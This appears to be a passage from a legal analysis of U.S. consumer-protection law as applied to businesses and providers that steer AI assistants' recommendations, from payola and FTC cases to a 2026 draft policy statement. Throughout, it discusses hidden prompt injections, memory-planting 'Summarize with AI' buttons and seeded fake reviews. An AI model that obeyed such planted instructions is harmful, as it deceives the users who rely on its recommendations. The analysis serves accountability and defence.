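Some economists think the 1960 law was a mistake. Coase (1979), in *Payola in Radio and Television Broadcasting*, began with the fact that radio plays sell records, so airtime is valuable as well as limited. *The FCC's Anti-Payola Enforcement* (Reidel, 2010) restates the argument that it makes sense to allocate airtime by price, so that it goes to those who value it most. A ban on payment suits established companies because it spares them from outbidding newcomers.

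The history of the music business gives this some support. Maloney describes how the large publishers tried to stop one another from paying performers, first through a trade association in 1916 and later through rules under a federal recovery law in 1933. The early pacts usually collapsed within weeks, according to Washington City Paper, because any company that secretly resumed paying gained an advantage over the rest. In the 1950s the established companies were losing ground to rock and roll. Four large record companies had 78% of Billboard's top ten hits from 1948 to 1955, but only 34% in 1959. Recording companies then supplied most of the testimony against payola. Their decline gave them a motive to testify, but it doesn't show that payola caused their losses, since listeners' tastes were changing at the same time.

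The usual reply to Coase's argument for letting a price allocate airtime is that payola deceives the audience. The economists Marie Connolly and Alan Krueger compared it to a professor who bribes a journal editor to publish his paper, when readers expect the journal to print the best work. Section 317 also allows payments that the station announces, so Coase's argument does not by itself justify keeping them secret.

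Reidel answers that announcements make it more expensive to advertise songs than hamburgers. He also argues that listeners wrongly think stations would choose songs on merit without payola, when stations choose whatever attracts the audience their advertisers want. In his example, a station with two listeners can play a song by Taylor Swift or one by Barbra Streisand. The station plays Swift's song because it brings in customers for McDonald's, the only advertiser, and the total benefit to everyone involved is $19. Streisand's song would produce $29, and if she could pay the station, she would outbid Swift and McDonald's together, $25 to $16.

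Most of that gain would go to Streisand. The two listeners together value her song at $16 and Swift's at $15. If one of them valued Streisand's song at $6 instead of $10, the listeners would be better off with Swift's, but Streisand would still win the bidding. Payola helps the audience in this example only because the highest bidder's song happens to be the one the audience prefers.

According to Maloney, the two might often coincide because record companies should spend the most on promoting songs they expect to succeed, and a disc jockey who plays bad songs for money will lose listeners. The philosopher Chris Bertram, in *Department of You Couldn't Make This Up* (2005), mocked a newspaper column based on Coase's argument as a claim that bribery helps the people who take bribes learn what is best.

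For AI recommendations, the argument about prices applies only when the seller pays the provider. The provider can then set a price, and it risks losing users if the recommendations are bad. The mattress maker that plants a hidden line pays the provider nothing, but the provider still bears the damage to its reputation. The maker's success depends on how well the line manipulates the model, which reveals little about how much the maker values the recommendation and nothing about the quality of the mattress.

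The argument about incumbents is stronger. Tang and colleagues found that assistants often name leading brands, so a new company with a good mattress may struggle to get mentioned. A broad ban on writing for assistants would help the brands they already name, but a disclosure rule would still let the newcomer publish its test results or buy a labelled advertisement. Secrecy does not reliably favour newcomers anyway, since a large company can afford more planted articles than a small one.

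Maloney's argument about reputation also depends on what is being recommended. He contrasts disc jockeys with doctors who take money from drug companies. Listeners soon know whether they like a song, but patients often cannot tell whether another drug would have been better for them. Someone who follows a bad restaurant tip will know by the end of the meal, but the blog reader whose assistant steers his savings into an overpriced fund may never find out, so his position is closer to the patient's.

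## What advertisers, agencies and tool sellers answer for

Payola law will not cover AI assistants unless Congress rewrites it, but Section 5 of the FTC Act already applies to businesses that try to steer them. The seller, its agency, the maker of the button and the owner of the website that carries the embedded instructions could each be liable, depending mostly on what they knew and what they could have stopped.

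### The seller

Under section 255.1(d) of the Endorsement Guides, an advertiser can be liable for a deceptive endorsement even when the endorser is not, as with the drug company that misled a dermatologist. So if a court treats an assistant's steered answer as an endorsement, the mattress maker can't defend itself by arguing that software cannot break the law. An advertiser may also be liable when the endorser is honest. The FTC gives the example of a television commercial in which someone truthfully describes results that most users do not get.

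Under Section 255.1(d), advertisers should also instruct their endorsers, monitor what they publish and correct violations. When the FTC revised the Guides in 2023, one commenter argued that an advertiser should answer only for endorsers under contract, and only if it had failed to instruct them properly or had told them to lie. Another called monitoring unreasonable. The FTC disagreed with both. Monitoring makes an FTC case against an advertiser less likely, though the agency may still bring one.

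For the supplement company, this would mean telling its bloggers to disclose that they are paid, reading what they write and dropping any who ignore the instruction. The company cannot instruct ChatGPT in the same way, but it can occasionally ask ChatGPT about the company's products and take down a page if the assistant starts repeating a false claim from that page.

### Agencies and review brokers

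Section 255.1(f) covers review brokers, companies that manage reputations, advertising and public relations agencies, and "other similar intermediaries". Any of them may be liable if it helps to create or spread an endorsement that it knows or should know is deceptive. The FTC's first draft covered intermediaries in general and listed several types. A commenter objected that "intermediaries" could include companies with no part in the misconduct, so the FTC narrowed the provision to specific types of business and others like them.

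The FTC does not count a business that merely provides production services, such as a studio that films a commercial without shaping its content. A web developer who pastes in a button the client has already written is probably in the same position. An agency that writes five reviews of a supplement nobody has taken plainly knows they are false. The words "should know" matter when an agency hires a freelancer and gets back five glowing reviews from five supposed customers the next morning, because the agency ought to ask who those people are.

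But section 255.1(f) applies only to endorsements, and the Guides are not law. An agency that hid a command in a web page could argue that it endorsed nothing. The FTC would then need a more general theory of liability, which it could take from a case about diet products.

### LeadClick and the fake news sites

In the Second Circuit's *FTC v. LeadClick Media, LLC* (2016), the defendant ran a network of affiliates, independent marketers who advertise other companies' products for a fee. LeanSpa, which sold weight-loss and colon-cleanse products online, hired LeadClick in September 2010. LeanSpa typically agreed to pay $35 to $45 for each person who signed up for a free trial through an affiliate's advertisement, and LeadClick passed on 80 to 90 percent of this to the affiliate. LeadClick billed LeanSpa a total of $22 million, which implies about half a million sign-ups at those rates.

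Some affiliates used fake news sites, with logos like those of real news outlets and photographs of supposed reporters who claimed to have tested the products. Many of the sites also carried praise from invented customers. An FTC investigator identified 24 affiliate sites that had each sent at least 1,000 people to LeanSpa through the network, and all 24 were fake news sites.

LeadClick argued that it had not written the deceptive material. The court answered that one deceptive scheme can have several perpetrators. A company is liable if it knows about the deception and either takes part directly or has authority to control it and lets it continue.

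Much of the evidence came from the company's own messages. One employee assured an affiliate that news-style pages were "totally fine". After a state sued another network, an affiliate considered removing the reporter's photograph from his site, and a LeadClick employee told him to keep it and "just add advertorial". Another employee advised that a weight loss of 10 to 12 pounds in four weeks would look more realistic than a larger one. LeadClick's standard contract required affiliates to submit their pages for approval. The company also bought advertising space on genuine news sites and resold it to affiliates who ran fake ones.

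The supplement company's agency would be in much the same position if it recruited the reviewers, edited their drafts and paid them. Reviews written for an assistant to find may have fewer human readers than LeadClick's pages did, but the agency's knowledge and control would be the same. Saying that everyone in the business does this would not help the agency either. A LeadClick employee testified that "everyone was using" fake news sites, and the court treated this as evidence that the company knew.

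The FTC had to prove knowledge on LeadClick's part, but not intent to deceive. That may be stricter than the "should know" standard in section 255.1(f). The Second Circuit referred to "at least some knowledge", while the Ninth Circuit had earlier held a cheque-processing company liable when it had reason to believe that many of its customers' cheques were unauthorised. An agency that avoided asking questions would therefore have a better defence in some courts than in others.

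The opinion also discusses IAB Marketing, which sold trade association memberships through outside telemarketers who described them as equivalent to major medical insurance. The company had not told them to say so, but it knew that they did and could have stopped them. The Eleventh Circuit rejected its argument that it could not be liable for what independent contractors said. A mattress maker that did not know its agency had hidden a line on the sleep forum could distinguish that case, at least until it found out.

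According to the FTC, LeadClick had to give up $11.9 million. The agency would find it harder to win that much today, because the Supreme Court later ruled in *AMG* that it could not use its usual method of obtaining refunds.

### Why Section 230 did not protect LeadClick

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. To be protected, a defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, and the claim must rest on information that someone else provided and treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information.

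The court doubted that LeadClick met the first condition. The only such service it could point to was a server that tracked customers on their way to LeanSpa's website, without their knowledge or any benefit to them. LeadClick clearly failed the second condition because its staff had helped develop the deceptive pages. It failed the third because the FTC was suing it over its own conduct, including its decision to let affiliates it controlled keep deceiving people.

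Goldman, in *Does the FTC Get a Free Pass From Section 230*, feared that the ruling would free consumer protection agencies from Section 230 altogether. His worry applies most strongly to the court's last reason. Any website owner can delete a post, so if failing to delete one counted as the owner's own deceptive act, Section 230 would protect very little. But the ruling can be read more narrowly, because LeadClick recruited the affiliates, paid them and edited their work.

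### Websites that carry someone else's hidden text

That narrower reading matters to the owner of the sleep forum where the mattress maker's agency hid a line in a comment. Courts have long treated message boards as interactive computer services. The agency wrote the comment, and a claim against the forum for carrying it would treat the forum as the comment's publisher, so Section 230 should protect the owner.

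It would probably do so even if the owner had ignored a complaint, because courts treat deciding whether to remove a post as part of a publisher's job. The agency that wrote the comment has no such protection.

Without Section 230, the owner would still have a good defence until someone reported the comment. Although she has authority over it, she does not know it is there and would not see it by reading the forum as her visitors do. Forum software could help her find it by stripping colours and font sizes from comments, which would make white text visible, and by flagging wording addressed to AI assistants. Neither measure requires her to judge whether a mattress is any good. A rule that made her check every comment for disguised advertising would be much more expensive and would rarely catch an embedded instruction, since few of those that researchers found on the web came from users' comments.

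A forum owner would lose her immunity if she took part in the unlawful conduct. The *LeadClick* opinion describes a company that paid researchers to obtain confidential phone records and then sold them. Another court denied that company immunity because it had specifically encouraged the unlawful content. The forum owner would have a similar problem if she sold agencies the right to post hidden text, but not if she sold only ordinary banner advertisements.

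### Supplying the means to deceive

A company that sells a tool may have no contact with the people its customers deceive. The FTC can sometimes still take action against it under the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine, which makes a business liable for giving others the means to mislead the public.

The doctrine goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), about a clothing manufacturer that falsely labelled its products as wool. The manufacturer argued that it had deceived nobody, since the shops it supplied knew the labels were false. The Supreme Court held it responsible anyway, because the shops' customers did not know. In a 1963 case, the Waltham Watch Company had licensed its famous name to a business that used it to make people think Waltham had made the clocks it sold. A trademark licence is normally harmless, but Waltham knew from complaints that the business was misleading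 people.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which the doctrine may apply:

1. The supplier provides deceptive marketing material, which a seller passes on to consumers.
2. The product or service is inherently deceptive.
3. The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5.

The order is also the last step in the case against Rytr, which did more than any other case to define how the doctrine applies to AI tools.

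### The Rytr case

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 functions, for tasks such as writing emails and song lyrics. In April 2021 it added one for testimonials and reviews. The user entered a few keywords and chose a tone, and the program wrote a review. In a 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that these reviews contained specific details the user had never supplied, so they would almost certainly be false if the user published them. The FTC counted 24 subscribers who had each generated more than 10,000 reviews.

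The FTC charged Rytr with supplying the means of deception and with an unfair practice. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the commission approved an order banning it from selling any service for generating reviews. Commissioners Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson dissented.

In their dissents, printed in the Federal Register (2024), Holyoak and Ferguson stressed that the FTC had not identified a single published review that Rytr had written, true or false. Holyoak thought the tool could help honest customers. Someone reviewing a dog shampoo might read a draft that mentioned shedding, realise that her dog was shedding more and correct the draft. Ferguson wrote that the majority's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils and word processors, since someone could use those to write a fake review. He compared Rytr's tool to the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court refused to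 ban in 1984 because people could use it lawfully as well as to infringe copyright.

Ferguson accepted that the supplier of a tool with lawful uses could still be liable if it knew that a customer would misuse the tool. He noted that the FTC had recently moved towards this position. It had dropped a provision on supplying the means to impersonate businesses and government agencies after commenters warned that it would punish unwitting suppliers. It had then proposed a version that required knowledge or reason to know.

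By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman. On December 22 he and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner on the order, voted 2–0 to set the Rytr order aside, with the company's consent. They said that the complaint had not described a violation of Section 5, and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, contrary to President Trump's AI policy, which required the FTC to review its past orders for such burdens.

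The legal criticism has some merit, because an unpublished fake review deceives nobody. Yet it is hard to imagine that someone generating 10,000 reviews is an honest customer. The commissioners conceded that these volumes were the closest the complaint came to showing knowledge, but said it still had to allege that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that its users were breaking the law with the reviews. A better investigation might have found evidence of that knowledge.

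No court ruled on this, and a future commission could return to the 2024 position. For now, a tool seller can expect the FTC to look for proof of actual misuse before it acts. The FTC said it would continue to pursue those who use AI to violate the law, so the withdrawal would not protect a business that published fake reviews generated by Rytr.

### What Rytr means for memory-planting plugins

A company that sells "Summarize with AI" buttons will compare itself to Rytr, because its plugin also has an honest use and the company never deals with the readers who click. The strength of that comparison depends on what the plugin contains when the company ships it.

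Suppose the plugin's maker writes its label, which promises only a summary, and its prompt, which also asks the assistant to remember the website as a trusted source. This looks like the first situation in the FTC's list, and resembles a case cited in the order, in which a manufacturer gave shops misleading price lists to show their customers. The blog's publisher only has to install the plugin, whereas Rytr's users had to request a review, choose its tone and decide whether to post it.

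If the plugin is instead an empty template for which each website writes its own label and prompt, the maker's position is much closer to Rytr's. The product as a whole is also not inherently deceptive, because a button labelled "Summarize and remember this site" could do exactly that.

A tool maker's advertising may show what it knew. Promoters promise that such tools will "build presence in AI memory", according to Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button*. Ferguson's dissent unintentionally shows why such language is risky, because it approves of the Supreme Court's decision in *Grokster*. The Court held that makers of file-sharing software could be liable, despite the software's lawful uses, because they had distributed it to promote copyright infringement.

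This argument has a gap, though, because a maker that advertises a place in the assistant's memory knows its customers want one but doesn't necessarily know that they will hide this from readers. Evidence that the maker advised customers to keep the label short and not mention memory would show that it knew, as would evidence that it kept supplying a website after readers had complained. Mufarrige said in March 2026 that condemning a technology because someone could misuse it was "inconsistent with the law and ordered liberty", so the FTC under its present leadership would probably want evidence of this kind. State officials enforce their own consumer protection laws and might act without it.

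### Lawsuits by competitors

A rival mattress company can sue without waiting for the FTC, because Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act lets businesses sue over false or misleading statements of fact in commercial advertising or promotion. The section doesn't require a payment between the advertiser and whoever repeats the message, so the lack of a deal between the mattress maker and the assistant's provider is no defence.

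In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court set out who can sue under the Lanham Act. The plaintiff must have lost sales or reputation as a direct result of the deception, for example because misled customers took their business elsewhere. The plaintiff need not be a direct competitor, and the Court let Static Control, which made parts for refurbished printer cartridges, sue the printer manufacturer Lexmark. A shopper misled into buying the wrong mattress cannot sue under the Act and would have to rely on state law.

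The closest case to a steered recommendation is *Ariix, LLC v. NutriSearch Corporation* (Lee and Collins, 2021), in which a supplement company sued the publisher and author of a printed guide that rated its products and its rivals'. The guide said that neither the publisher nor the author, Lyle MacWilliam, was associated with any manufacturer in it, but Ariix alleged that they had a secret arrangement with its competitor Usana.

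MacWilliam had been a Usana sales representative and a member of its advisory board. Ariix alleged that he gave up both positions after another company exposed them, telling Usana that he would create "more of a third-party appearance" and asking it to support him through speaking fees. Usana allegedly agreed in return for the top rating, and its payments grew to more than 90% of his income. In 2008 it stopped paying him because other companies had won the same medal. Usana then received the guide's newly created "Editor's Choice" award and paid MacWilliam $90,000 for a speaking tour.

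The Ninth Circuit had to assume that these allegations were true, because the trial judge had dismissed the case before either side presented evidence. Judge Lee wrote that the First Amendment did not block the lawsuit, because a guide rigged for money was closer to paid promotion than to a product review. He called the decision narrow and said that merely failing to disclose a bias would not necessarily turn a review into advertising.

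His distinction between fact and opinion is more useful for AI assistants. Ariix could not sue over the guide's five-star ratings because they were opinions. The guide claimed to base them on science, but someone still had to choose which criteria to count. The company could sue over the guide's claim of independence, which was either true or false, and over the guide's refusal to give it a medal, which implied that Ariix had failed to meet certain manufacturing and laboratory standards.

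On this reasoning, a rival would have trouble challenging the mattress maker's hidden line. "Rank this mattress first" is a command, not a statement of fact, and "this is the best mattress" is ordinary boasting. The rival would have to argue that the maker is responsible for the assistant's implied claim to have made a fair comparison, and no court is bound to accept that argument. A rival could much more easily challenge a hidden line that cited an invented laboratory test, or the supplement company's five reviews if the websites were labeled independent.

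The Ninth Circuit's test in *Ariix* also requires the defendant to have been trying to sell its own goods, but the guide promoted Usana's. The majority sent the question of whose products the advertising must promote back to the trial court. Judge Collins dissented because he thought flattering reviews written in the hope of more business did not make their writers Usana's agents.

In April 2023 the trial court sided with Ariix on this point. It found that the alleged hidden payments gave the guide's authors a stake in Usana's sales, and that Ariix had plausibly described an agency relationship (Tushnet, 2023, *Agency liability theory satisfies "commercial advertising or promotion" requirement*). Agency required only that Usana have the right to control the guide, and its alleged demands that MacWilliam change his rating method suggested that it did.

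A rival suing the mattress maker does not need to address this question, because the maker is selling its own mattress. The ruling helps more against an agency that writes fake independent reviews for a client, because the agency has agreed to follow the client's wishes for money. The ruling does not make the AI assistant anyone's agent. A hidden instruction may control the assistant, but the provider never agreed to give the maker that right.

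Even with a good legal theory, a rival might lose too little to justify a lawsuit. Suppose the hidden line diverts 200 sales a year from other companies, each worth $300 in profit. A rival that would have made 5% of those sales would lose ten sales, or $3,000 a year. It would also need to show that the line changed the assistant's answers, and that a competitor hadn't planted the text to embarrass the maker. Lawsuits are more realistic in small markets, such as the one where Ariix considered itself Usana's fiercest competitor, or when the rival mainly wants a court to order the text removed.

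### The button case with three defendants

Suppose the financial blog earns commission on the funds it recommends and pays an agency to increase its traffic from AI assistants. The agency installs a free plugin on the blog and on 30 other clients' websites. The plugin's standard label is "Summarize with AI", but its standard prompt contains both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the site as a trusted source. In the blog's prompt, the agency replaces "a trusted source" with "the best source on investing".

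The publisher could say that it ordered a summary button and left the details to the agency. This would help show good faith, but the publisher used the button to make a promise to its own readers on its own website, and Section 5 does not require an intent to deceive. A better defence is that the extra request made no difference. Microsoft found that the effect of such prompts varied between assistants and over time, so the publisher could test the button on the main assistants and show that none of them stored the request. The FTC would reply that the publisher paid for the request because it was supposed to make a difference. If the tests showed that several assistants did store it, the publisher would have few arguments left.

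The agency cannot claim that it only provided production services, because it rewrote the prompt and could have removed the request at any time. Under *LeadClick*, its liability then depends on whether it knew that the button was deceptive. Its best defence is that the prompt appears on the reader's screen, so it honestly believed that readers could see what they were agreeing to. That was more plausible before February 2026, when Microsoft publicly described these buttons as a way of secretly manipulating assistants. An agency that was still installing them months later would have to explain why it had not at least changed the label. An email from a client asking whether readers would notice could be enough to prove that the agency knew.

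Of the three, the plugin maker has the best chance of avoiding liability, since it can cite the withdrawal of the Rytr order and point out that any website can edit the label and the prompt. But in this example the 31 websites started with the maker's wording, and only an unusually careful customer would have changed the label. The maker's defence would be far stronger if the memory request were off by default and the label changed automatically when a customer switched it on.

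A rival blog could sue under the Lanham Act, but "the best source on investing" is an opinion. The suit would probably fail unless the prompt also contained a false factual claim, such as an award the promoted blog had never won.

The FTC would have the easiest case against the publisher, but an order against it would fix only one website, while an order against the agency would fix 31. If the maker had to change the plugin's default label, every website that later installed the plugin would start with an accurate one, even though the maker gave the plugin away and might have no profits to surrender.

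## Assistant providers that are paid or promise neutrality

A publisher or an agency can only influence an assistant from outside. The provider controls the model, the ranking of sources and the screen where the answer appears, and it could sell influence over any of them. If a hotel chain pays the provider to put its hotels first, the law is fairly clear, because the FTC has dealt with much the same arrangement in search engines since 2002. The law is less clear when a provider promises neutral answers and a third party biases them without paying anyone.

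### Search engines that sold their rankings

In 2001 Commercial Alert, a consumer group, complained to the FTC that several search engines were mixing paid results with unpaid ones. FTC staff took no formal action, but in June 2002 they sent search companies a letter. The letter recommended that the companies clearly distinguish results whose rank someone had paid for, explain any fees they charged websites merely for inclusion in the index, and say nothing misleading about how they chose their results.

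In June 2013, FTC staff wrote to two dozen search companies because labels on paid results had become harder to notice. Some companies marked advertisements with a background so pale that many screens barely showed it. The staff reasoned that people expect a search engine to rank ordinary results by relevance and not by payment. They asked for a plainly worded label next to the paid results and visible shading or a border. If a phone answers a spoken request for a nearby restaurant with an advertisement, they wrote, it should say so loudly and slowly enough for an ordinary listener to follow. They added that paid results should remain distinguishable whatever form search took in future.

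An assistant that looks up hotels and picks one performs the function of a search engine, so its provider would struggle to argue that this advice does not apply. Hidden payment arguably matters more in an assistant, because it may name only one hotel, whereas a page of search results gives the traveller ten links to compare.

The letters were only staff advice, but the commissioners themselves issued the statement on deceptively formatted advertisements in December 2015, and the Federal Register published it the following year. It requires a label that people can notice and understand when they would otherwise mistake an advertisement for independent content. In a guide issued with the statement, FTC staff recommended "Ad" or "Advertisement" and advised against "Promoted", which readers might take to mean that the publisher recommends the product. That ambiguity would be worse in an assistant,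 because its users have asked it for a recommendation.

LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, told visitors that its rankings were objective and that payment did not affect them. The FTC alleged in 2020 that LendEDU had sold the rankings to the highest bidders, and that most of its favourable reviews on another site came from its employees, their friends and their relatives. LendEDU settled for $350,000. No court tested the allegations, but the FTC relied on a conventional theory, that the company had made a false factual claim about its own conduct.

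### What the hotel chain's money buys

Suppose the provider's software scores each hotel in Lisbon for relevance, giving an independent hotel 82 and the chain's hotel 80. The chain pays for a three-point bonus, which lifts its hotel to 83 and into first place. The provider could truthfully say that relevance accounts for nearly all of the score, but the payment decided which hotel the traveller saw first. In their 2013 letter, FTC staff treated specialised results as advertising even if payment was only part of the reason for them. With a one-point bonus, the chain's hotel would have stayed second and this traveller would have lost nothing. A promise that payment never affects rankings would still be false if the bonus changed the order in other searches.

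If a hotel chain pays for a position in an assistant's list of recommendations, a "Sponsored" label next to the hotel's name would disclose that. The label would not be enough if the payment also led the assistant to call the hotel quiet or leave out complaints about the bar downstairs. The provider would then need a basis for the praise, as any advertiser would. The label also would not disclose that the payment had removed a better hotel from the list.

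The label also has to inform users. The label in the e-book experiment did not reliably change what people chose, but that alone does not make a label inadequate, because disclosure may inform people without changing their minds. A label that many users miss, as in the smaller chatbot experiment, is a bigger problem. A provider whose own tests gave that result would struggle to argue to the FTC that its disclosure was clear. In a spoken answer, the disclosure is safest before the hotel's name, because a listener cannot look back for it.

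If a travel website runs the assistant under its own name and sells the top places in its recommendations without the provider's knowledge, the website is in LendEDU's position. The provider is more like a company whose customer has misused its tool, unless it helped design the scheme or learned of it and could have stopped it. If the website openly belongs to one hotel chain, travellers will expect its assistant to recommend that chain, so there is little to disclose.

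### Advertising and promises of independence

Microsoft put advertisements in its Bing chatbot in 2023, and Google later added them to AI-generated answers in its search engine. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI said it would label the advertisements, place them below the answers and keep them from influencing the answers. In February, Anthropic promised that Claude would carry no advertising and that advertisers would not influence its responses. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had written to OpenAI and other AI companies in January with concerns about advertising in chatbots. A senator's letter creates no legal duty, but a company's written reply could become evidence if the company later acted differently.

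These promises make the FTC's work easier, because without one the agency has to show that users expect an assistant's recommendations to be free of hidden payments. If OpenAI's advertisements did influence ChatGPT's answers, the agency could use contracts, ranking software and internal messages to compare the company's promises with its conduct. The FTC also generally presumes that an express claim about a product matters to buyers. A claim of independence is either true or false, as in the *Ariix* case.

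Promises of neutrality need careful wording, as OpenAI's Instant Checkout shows. When OpenAI introduced the feature in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on purchases made inside ChatGPT and said the fee did not influence product results. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout. This does not contradict OpenAI's statement, which was about which products ChatGPT suggests rather than which merchant sells them, and a quick checkout may be useful to the buyer. Still, a merchant that paid no fee could rank below one that did, and someone who had read only OpenAI's statement would probably not expect that.

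Providers also warn users that answers may be wrong. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that favours market-based regulation, collected such warnings from the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and argued that they undercut any claim that the providers promised accuracy. That is a fair answer to a complaint about mistakes, but it does not help a provider that takes the hotel chain's money, because a warning about errors does not tell users about the payment.

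### When an outsider influences the answer

A provider could break a promise of independence without taking money, depending on what it promised. The table compares three promises with three events. The promises are simplified versions of what a provider might say.

| Promise to users | Provider sells a hotel the top place | Assistant obeys the mattress maker's hidden line | Assistant believes five fake supplement reviews |
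|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers cannot pay us to change answers | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| No business can secretly influence our answers | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| We design our assistant to give you the best answer it can | Probably broken | Probably kept | Probably kept |

The promises that OpenAI and Anthropic made about advertising are closest to the first row. Because they were made about the sale of advertising, most readers would take them to cover businesses that pay the provider. That would exclude the mattress maker, which has bought nothing from OpenAI. One could argue that "advertisers" includes any company promoting its products, and that a user who hears that advertisers have no influence will be less wary of all of them, but the FTC would want survey evidence for that reading.

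Section 5 does not require an intent to deceive, so a provider that made the second promise could violate the statute the first time a hidden instruction steered its assistant, even though the provider was also a victim. The promise would have been reckless, given what researchers have published about indirect prompt injection. A sensible lawyer would replace it with a promise that covers only what the provider controls. Users would then learn less about the risk that outsiders pose, an unfortunate effect of holding companies to their promises.

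The third promise states an aim, and a company can sincerely try and still fail. But if the provider knows that a particular trick works and doesn't fix it for a year because of the cost, its claim to be trying is harder to believe. The dispute then becomes more about whether a provider has a duty to block outside instructions than about the promise.

In the button case, the provider can also say that its assistant behaved as promised, because it followed what looked like the reader's own instruction.

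### The FTC's proposed statement on steering

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader theory that does not depend on an express promise of independence. The draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on July 7 and was open for comment until the end of the month. An executive order of December 2025 had told the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when state laws require companies to alter the truthful outputs of AI models. The draft therefore discusses Colorado's AI law at length, because the FTC thinks it could push companies into distorting answers to avoid liability for discrimination.

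The FTC reasons that AI companies have told consumers, directly and by implication, that their systems aim to produce the best output that technology and resources allow, and that consumers have come to rely on this. In its view, a company that then steers its system towards "unexpected objectives" and away from those that users set or reasonably expect is likely to deceive them. The company's marketing is the representation, the hidden objective makes it misleading, and the FTC infers that users would care.

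A company could avoid liability by disclosing "clearly and conspicuously" that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what users request and expect. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), a marketing trade article, a disclaimer in the terms of service would not satisfy the FTC, and a single notice that later appeared only in fine print probably would not either. The further the system departed from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure would have to be. For the hotel chain's placement, this suggests a notice with each paid recommendation rather than a sentence shown once when the user opens an account.

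The theory does not cover ordinary errors. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that the FTC attributes hallucinations, which are false statements a model produces unprompted, to technical and resource limits rather than design decisions.

Security filtering is a deliberate design choice, so that exception does not cover it. Paubox, an email company, interprets the draft as leaving cybersecurity protections alone in its blog post *FTC says secretly steering AI outputs may mislead users*. That fits the theory, because someone who asks for a good mattress wants the assistant to ignore a command hidden by a mattress maker. The boundary is less certain when filtering has side effects. In Paeng's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 downgraded a whole brand of earbuds because of one planted command. If that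 was an accident of training, it resembles an error. A provider that deliberately excluded brands to punish manipulation would be putting deterrence ahead of the user's request, and would be wise to disclose this. PPC Land notes that the FTC has not defined where routine safety training ends and prohibited steering begins.

### Does it cover commercial steering?

The FTC (2026) mentioned only "undisclosed ideological objectives" in its announcement, and Chairman Andrew Ferguson asked the public about the subversion of AI systems "for ideological ends". On that description, the statement would not cover a provider that sells hotel placements.

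The draft itself is broader. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a submission from a technology policy think tank, quotes a passage that declares a company's motives irrelevant, "whether motivated by profit, shaping public opinion, or anything else". Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026) concludes that the theory applies equally to steering for commercial profit. *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, likewise describes the theory as covering any goal other than the one the user expected. The draft's wording supports these readings. A provider that sells the top place to a hotel chain is pursuing revenue instead of the traveller's request, and few travellers would expect that. But the FTC's examples concern ideology, so the draft is weak evidence that the agency plans to look for paid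 recommendations. The agency could still pursue them under its older policies on search results and disguised advertising.

The FTC's theory probably does not cover steering that the provider did not intend. The FTC writes about companies that steer their systems and about what they design those systems to do. A provider with no hidden objective would have nothing to put in the suggested disclosure about the mattress maker's line. The hidden-text case is closer to hallucination than to steering, because a model that mistakes a stranger's text for an instruction has a technical limitation. The seeded-source case is even further from the theory, because the assistant's objective was still to answer accurately when five fake reviews misled it.

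A harder case between the two is a provider that buys its search results from a company that sells inclusion in its index, and never asks how the results are chosen. The provider aims only to give a good answer, but payments to its supplier shape that answer. The draft's language fits this case poorly. The staff's 2002 letter to search companies fits better because it addressed paid inclusion directly, though here one business sells inclusion and another shows the answer.

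The Federal Register lists the statement as a proposal, and no final version seems to have followed. Even if adopted, it would not have the force of law, as the technology and civil liberties groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) point out in joint comments opposing the draft. The FTC would still have to prove in court what users expect, although Stanford Law School predicts that the statement would shift the burden to companies, which would have to rebut the presumption that users expect undistorted answers. Judges would also interpret Section 5 for themselves.

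The FTC's draft offers little evidence about what consumers expect. Szóka and colleagues object that its only outside source is a Forbes article about an Anthropic study, in which 8.7% of users checked facts. The FTC took this to mean that people trust the system to pursue their objectives, but they may just have been too busy to check. Survey evidence on a narrower question, such as whether people expect an assistant's hotel recommendations to be for sale, would be easier to collect and much more useful against a paid provider.

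### The free-speech objections

The First Amendment gives advertising less protection than most other speech. Under the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson* decision of 1980, the government can prohibit misleading commercial speech. Speech that only proposes a sale is plainly commercial. For mixed cases, the Court in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) considered whether the speech was an advertisement, whether it referred to a product and whether the speaker had an economic motive. No single factor was enough, but together they made a condom manufacturer's informational pamphlets commercial.

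An assistant's answer about the causes of the First World War is not commercial speech merely because the user pays for a subscription. A recommendation that a hotel chain has bought looks more like commercial speech, because the seller is paying to have its product promoted. Szóka and colleagues want the FTC to stay away from the content of AI answers, but they agree with the agency that product advice shaped by a hidden financial interest may be deceptive, and they cite the 2013 letter.

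They object to a federal standard of accuracy. Their main authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back for further analysis, but its majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. The majority also wrote that Texas could not defend its law by saying that the platforms were biased against conservatives, because it is "no job for government" to correct the balance of private speech.

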